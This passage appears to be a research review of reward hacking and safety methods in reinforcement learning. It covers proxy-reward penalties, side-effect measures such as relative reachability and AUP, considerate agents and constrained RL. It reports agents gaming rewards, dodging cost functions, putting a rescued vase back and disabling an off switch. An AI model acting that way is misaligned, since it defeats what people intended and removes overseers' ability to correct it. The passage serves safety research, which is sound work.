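In the tomato task, a robot in a small grid world is meant to water plants, but its proxy reward also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. In the language-model task, a small learned model of human preferences served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The researchers did not train on the larger one because they found a policy could hack it too.

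Both kinds of penalty prevented the collapse in every task, but in the epidemic and diabetes tasks, the penalty that compares actions left the new policy no better than the trusted one. Taking training on the true reward as the upper limit, the penalty that compares occupancy measures gained 84 percent of the possible improvement in traffic, 86 percent in diabetes treatment and only 11 percent in the epidemic. A penalty for differing from the trusted policy will keep the agent away from the best behaviour if that behaviour is very different from anything the trusted policy does.

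These are the best results for each method, though, because the researchers tried a range of penalty weights and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the weight this way. Some versions of the method are also less reliable than others. In the traffic task, a version that compared states but not actions and used a milder measure of difference had a median of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong.

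*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how to correct a proxy with human feedback, and proves that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy. The repaired reward is therefore not hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The feedback supplies some of the missing information about the true reward, but someone has to be able to provide it.

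### Rewards written by people

Most designers write and adjust rewards without any such proof. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The true measure of a task is often too sparse for an agent to learn from, so designers write a more informative reward, train an agent, look at the result, then adjust the reward and repeat.

Designers can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm they use. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that a reward can suit one algorithm and its settings but not others, and they found similar overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. Pan's traffic experiments show how this could cause harm. Smaller networks optimised the reward by merging, but larger networks given the same reward blocked the ramp.

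The experts also tended to judge each action in each state separately, by comparing it with the other actions. Learning algorithms add rewards up over time, so judgements that are reasonable individually can produce a bad total. The bicycle is an example, since riding towards the goal does deserve more reward than riding away. Another is the traffic reward that a car could keep collecting by never leaving the road.

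A designer can catch some of these mistakes before training by adding up the reward for a few complete runs, including silly ones such as a bicycle riding in circles. This check only catches behaviour the designer thinks of, and few people would have thought of a blocker that wins by lying on the ground.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write reward functions. *Eureka* (2023) describes an early system in which GPT-4 wrote them as code for simulated robots. The system trained agents on these rewards, gave GPT-4 a report on how training had gone, and prompted it for better ones. The rewards did at least as well as those written by human experts on every task in the Isaac collection and on 15 of 20 tasks in a second collection that tested dexterity. Rewards from the weaker GPT-3.5 did worse but still matched or beat the human ones on most Isaac tasks.

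Most of the rewards that Eureka produced correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, even where they led to better performance. Its developers take this as evidence that it can discover new principles of reward design. The weak correlation also means a person can't check such a reward simply by comparing it with their own. The comparison of performance measured success at the task, so a reward that led to the same success through rougher behavior would have scored just as well.

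The 2025 Gran Turismo experiment by Ma and colleagues is more informative about conduct because it tested sportsmanship as well as speed. A language model wrote the rewards, and the system produced acceptable driving far more reliably when a person commented on the agents than when another model did. The models could evidently write the code but were less good at noticing what was wrong with an agent's behaviour and asking for the right correction.

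A reward based on a language model's judgement can also lead to new exploits, as the NetHack agent and the false Oracle suggest. Dharna and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models have not solved the problem of misspecified objectives and can make it worse. Their case studies show that this happens but not how often. There is good reason to expect it, though, because even if a language model can state that people dislike being rammed, that has no effect on a racing agent unless the model writes it into the reward.

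### What the designer would have to know

Each proof removes one unknown for the designer but depends on another. Potential-based shaping is safe for any potential, but the designer must already have the right reward. To find one of Skalse's safe proxies for a finite list of policies, the designer must know how the true reward ranks those policies.

To apply the theorem about correlated proxies, the designer needs a trusted policy and an estimate of r, the correlation between proxy and true reward, but doesn't have to write down the true reward. In principle, people could provide the estimate by scoring a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour. They would be judging ordinary driving, which is easier than imagining every possible exploit.

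Rare but serious harm is the hardest thing to estimate in this way. Suppose that a proxy for driving has a standard deviation of 1 per step, and that the true reward is the same except that it subtracts 100 for a collision with another car. Under the trusted policy, collisions occur once in 10,000 steps and are unrelated to the proxy reward. The correlation between the two rewards is then about 0.71. But a sample of 1,000 steps has a 90 percent chance of containing no collisions, and in such a sample the proxy and the true reward are identical. The designer would estimate r as 1, and the theorem's formula for the weight of the penalty,

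λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, would give 0 instead of 0.71. Nothing would then keep the new policy close to the trusted one. A designer who suspected the problem could search the records for collisions and correct the estimate, but could also add a term for collisions to the reward.

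## Adding penalties and limits for harm to others

A penalty for collisions protects other agents only from collisions. Sony AI's designers knew that racing cars ram each other, so they could penalise it, but few designers would think to penalise a hider for pushing a motionless seeker into a corner. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to protect bystanders without listing every possible harm.

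### Charging for lost options

A side-effect penalty keeps the task reward r and subtracts a charge for changing the world:

r − β × d(s, s′).

Here s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. The designer doesn't have to specify which changes are bad. With a suitable β, an agent walks around a vase because breaking it would save only a few steps, but it still breaks eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

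Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured the departure by what the agent can no longer reach. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes n steps, the reachability R(x, y) is γⁿ, or zero if there is no route. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all N states y:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0).

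In one test grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to its starting position, so a penalty for irreversible actions is the same for both routes. Suppose there are ten states, γ is 1, and the push to the right makes two states unreachable while the push into the corner makes six unreachable. Relative reachability is then 0.2 for the push to the right and 0.6 for the push into the corner. With β at 10, the penalty for the corner is 4 points larger, which outweighs the 2 points lost by taking two extra steps. In the experiments, agents with this penalty took the safer route, while agents with no penalty or a plain reversibility penalty pushed the box into the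 corner.

### What to compare the world with

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, can make the agent stop events that it should leave alone. Krakovna and colleagues call this failure *interference*, and they showed it with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt doesn't get it there any sooner. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi anyway, because once the customer had eaten it, the agents could no longer reach any state in which the sushi still existed. Agents with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

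If the penalty compares the world with how it would be had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer eats it in that world too. But this comparison caused a problem in a second test, where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. Under several versions of the penalty, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

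The researchers' preferred baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change is penalized once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. This baseline avoided both failures in these tests, but it still requires a sensible definition of doing nothing. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car is no worse than the baseline and brings the agent no penalty.

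### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses the reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two such goals, and that after doing nothing the agent could earn 10 on one and 6 on the other. If knocking a person over changes these values to 4 and 7, the changes add up to 7. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the charge is 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29.

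The formula penalizes an agent for gaining options as well as for losing them, because an agent gains options when it disables its off switch. Agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch.

The team tested AUP in five small grids. In one, a person paces across the agent's route, and an ordinary learner bumps into the person on its way to the goal. In another, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should let it reach them. The full version of AUP passed all five tests, but it planned with a perfect model of each grid. A version without a model disabled the off switch, and a version that used the starting state as its baseline blocked the pallet.

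These tests also show how a heavy penalty can stop useful work. Reaching the goal ends the run, which reduces the agent's future return on every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty for finishing is λ. The reward for finishing is 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

AUP protects the pacing person only indirectly, because the auxiliary goals are the agent's own and the formula has no term for what the person wants or can do.

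Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in a much larger world. This was the grid described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which is based on Conway's Game of Life, so cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agents earned reward for creating or removing certain patterns. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells, which did not affect the reward, ended up from where they would have been without the agent. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the agents to learn about many random goals, so the researchers trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

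| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state produced fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks. But it also reduced the agent's reward, usually to zero where new cells appeared at random. When the researchers raised λ too far, AUP agents stopped moving.

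These are good results for avoiding accidental damage in a complicated world, but the green cells are not agents with interests. Turner and colleagues write that they neither assume nor model the presence of another agent.

A recent extension, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts λ while the system runs and gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This should reduce the guesswork in choosing λ, but the guarantee covers only the outcomes that someone has defined as undesirable.

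### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want to do something else in the same place later. When a run ends, the agent receives an extra reward of

β Σ F(i) γⁿ⁽ⁱ⁾,

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i and n(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. At earlier steps it receives a fraction 1 − γ of this amount.

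On its own, this reward also leads to interference. Suppose a possible later task requires the sushi, the agent could complete it in two steps, and γ is 0.9. Taking the sushi off the belt is then worth 0.81 on that task, and letting the customer eat it is worth nothing. The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and to give credit for a task only when both agents could have completed it. In a world without chance, the credit becomes the smaller of the two agents' values of γⁿ. Since the customer eats the sushi if nobody acts, the credit for the sushi task is zero whatever the real agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such worlds the modified reward never gives the agent a reason to depart from the default.

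The corrected method avoided both interference and side effects in four small grids when it used exact calculations. A fifth grid, with three boxes and three coins, needed too much memory for exact calculations, so a neural network approximated them. The agent using this approximation caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

The method compares the world with one in which the agent has done nothing since the start of the run. This is the same baseline that led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The team defends it with the example of an agent that opens a door to go shopping. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A baseline that leaves out only the agent's latest action treats the broken vase as the default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the agent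 had done nothing since the start, the vase would have stayed intact, so the method's baseline does give it a reason. However, closing the door and putting the rescued vase back both undo something the agent did, so a baseline that rewards one can also reward the other unless the designer specifies which effects the task was meant to have.

### Giving weight to what others lose

Another approach is to put other agents' interests into the reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a term at the end of a run for how well others can do afterwards:

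r + γα Σ P(V) V(s′),

where s′ is the final state, each V is a possible measure of the return others can expect from that state, P(V) is its probability, and α is a "caring coefficient".

Their kitchen tests show why it isn't enough to preserve the agent's own abilities. In one, cooking contaminates the kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy. An agent that considered only its own future tasks did a quick clean, which was enough for itself but not for the next cook. An agent that considered the next cook's return also disinfected the kitchen. In another test, a tall agent that considered only itself put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent took longer to get it.

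In an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also tested two agents acting at the same time. Each agent needed the only key to a factory, and every step carried a 1-point penalty.

| Weight on the other agent (α) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

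With a very low weight, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it would lose the first agent 1 point and save the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, although it loses as many points by waiting as the second agent gains.

A high weight can also harm a third party. In another example, one agent's garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and the owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. With a weight of 10 on the owner, the acting agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced another agent to take a longer route. The agent can also avoid the final penalty by never finishing if others can expect only negative returns. The researchers prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, for example if the agent receives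 a negative reward at every step and later rewards count in full.

For this method, the designer has to supply the other agents' probable rewards or returns on a common scale. The researchers also assume that these other agents follow fixed policies. If the estimates are wrong, the trained agent may do harm while scoring well. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) requires less information because its agent estimates another agent's reward by imagining itself in that agent's place. This only works if the two agents have similar goals, so an agent without an allergy would misjudge the contaminated kitchen.

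In a zero-sum contest, adding the opponent's reward with a weight below 1 achieves nothing. The opponent's reward is −r, so the total is

r + α(−r) = (1 − α)r,

which ranks every policy as r does. A hider with this reward would still take the seekers' ramps. At a weight of exactly 1 it would be indifferent to the outcome, and above 1 it would try to lose.

### Envy, guilt and fines

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalised differences between agents' rewards, following a model from behavioural economics. With N players, player i has the utility

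Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums cover the other players. The term with α is a simple model of envy, and the term with β a simple model of guilt. Because players in these games earn rewards at different times, the researchers used running totals that fade with time, and let every agent observe everyone's total.

Groups of five agents played two grid games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the field to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of agents with guilt did much better, and two members regularly did the cleaning. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single agent with envy made the harvest more sustainable.

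The envious agent did this by fining others. Every player had a beam that cost its user 1 point and its target 50. Suppose an agent with α at 5 and no guilt has 2 points, while the other four have 10 each. Its utility is 2 − 5 × 8 = −38. If it fines one of them, it has 1 point, and three players are still 9 points ahead, so its utility rises to

1 − (5/4) × 27 = −32.75.

The agent gains from the fine because it hurts the target, so the term meant to improve the group's behaviour created an incentive to use harm as a means. Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines in Harvest. Agents with guilt avoided these losses, but others could easily exploit them, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

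### Limits instead of prices

In all these methods, an agent will still do harm if the gain exceeds the charge. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on harm. The designer writes a cost function alongside the reward and asks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward J_r(π) subject to

J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the expected cost and d is the limit. The usual method turns this back into a penalty, but adjusts its size automatically. The agent maximises

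J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

and after each round of training the multiplier λ changes to

max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η sets how fast it moves. With a limit of 10 and η at 0.01, an average cost of 30 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 5 lowers it by 0.05.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is easier to choose a limit on harm than the size of a penalty for it. A designer can't tell before training whether a penalty will be too small to prevent harm or so large that the agent learns nothing. Sony AI had this problem with its collision penalties, which made some agents pull over and wait.

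OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated control tasks with separate scores for reward and cost. Its main benchmark had 18 environments with randomised layouts. The researchers were surprised that algorithms that adjusted a penalty multiplier did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that recalculates the penalty at every update. The benchmark was about avoiding harmful mistakes while learning, not about restraining an agent that gains from another's loss.

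For simple problems, a theorem guarantees that the right multiplier leads to the best policy within the limit. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't cover its agents, which use neural networks and see only part of the state. It therefore reports how often the agents broke the limits.

### What a limit still allows

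A limit on average harm permits any individual harm, provided the average stays within the limit. In the earlier racing example, giving way earned nothing, a clean pass earned 20 points with a 50 percent chance of contact, and ramming earned 60. Suppose the designer allows an average of 0.5 contacts per encounter, which lets the agent pass cleanly every time. If the agent instead rams in half its encounters and gives way in the rest, it still averages 0.5 contacts but earns an average of 30 points instead of 20. With a lower limit, the agent would ram less and give way more, but it still wouldn't choose clean passes, because ramming earns 60 points per contact and clean passing only 40. With a limit of zero, it would always give way.

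Ray and colleagues list stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability of a very costly run or the average cost of the worst runs. These limits help with rare disasters, but they also depend on what the cost function measures. If it counts ramming and a light touch as one contact each, stricter limits can't distinguish between them.

Agents can also game the cost function. Baker's hiders avoided a penalty for approaching the walls by pushing the seekers with a long box, and a limit on the same quantity would not have prevented this. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, and that designers can reuse a rule such as not striking a human because it applies to many tasks. That is an advantage, but a cost function is still a proxy for harm,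 and Skalse's result on hackability gives no reason to expect a simple one to be safe.

### Limits for teams

Most recent work on multiple agents assumes they are on the same side. In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) train teammates to post short warnings on a shared board when they detect a hazard, including signals that they intend to yield. The team shares one reward and one cost budget. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) also gives the team a single budget for each run. A shared budget doesn't control how the cost is distributed, so a team allowed a total of 10 could put all 10 on one member. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by using a separate limit for each agent, though the agents still share a reward.

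Training is also becoming more efficient. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes a method that learns a model of the world, including the quantities its constraints limit, and trains mostly inside that model. In a typical StarCraft test, the better of the methods without such a model needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions with the game. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) handles large groups by assuming that one agent's actions don't affect another's state. This assumption suits agents that only share a resource, but it excludes blocking and ramming.

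### Accidents and incentives

The tests differ in what the agent stood to gain from the damage.

| Method | Who or what was at risk | What the damage was worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability and future tasks | Boxes, vases, a customer's meal | A shorter route, or nothing |
| AUP | A pacing person, green cells | A shorter route, or easier work |
| Weighing others' returns | The next user of a kitchen or key | One or two steps |
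| Inequity aversion | Four other players | More apples in the short term |
| Team limits in the 2026 work | Teammates | Nothing directly, since they share a reward |

The inequity aversion experiments gave agents the strongest incentive to harm others, because an agent at first earns more reward by taking apples and leaving the cleaning to others. Even there, the others' loss is a side effect, since a greedy agent would do just as well if the rest had a separate supply. Likewise, the agent that leaves with the key gains because it saves a step, not because the other agent fails. None of these experiments tested whether the method would stop an agent whose best route to reward was to disable another agent. Sony AI's collision penalties were tested under that kind of incentive, since agents could gain places by ramming opponents, but the designers had to specify the harm in advance.

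The general penalties may not deter harm to other agents. In Gathering, a player hit by the beam returns after a fixed time and the apples regrow, so the shot makes no state permanently unreachable. A relative reachability penalty with γ = 1 would therefore be zero for the shot.
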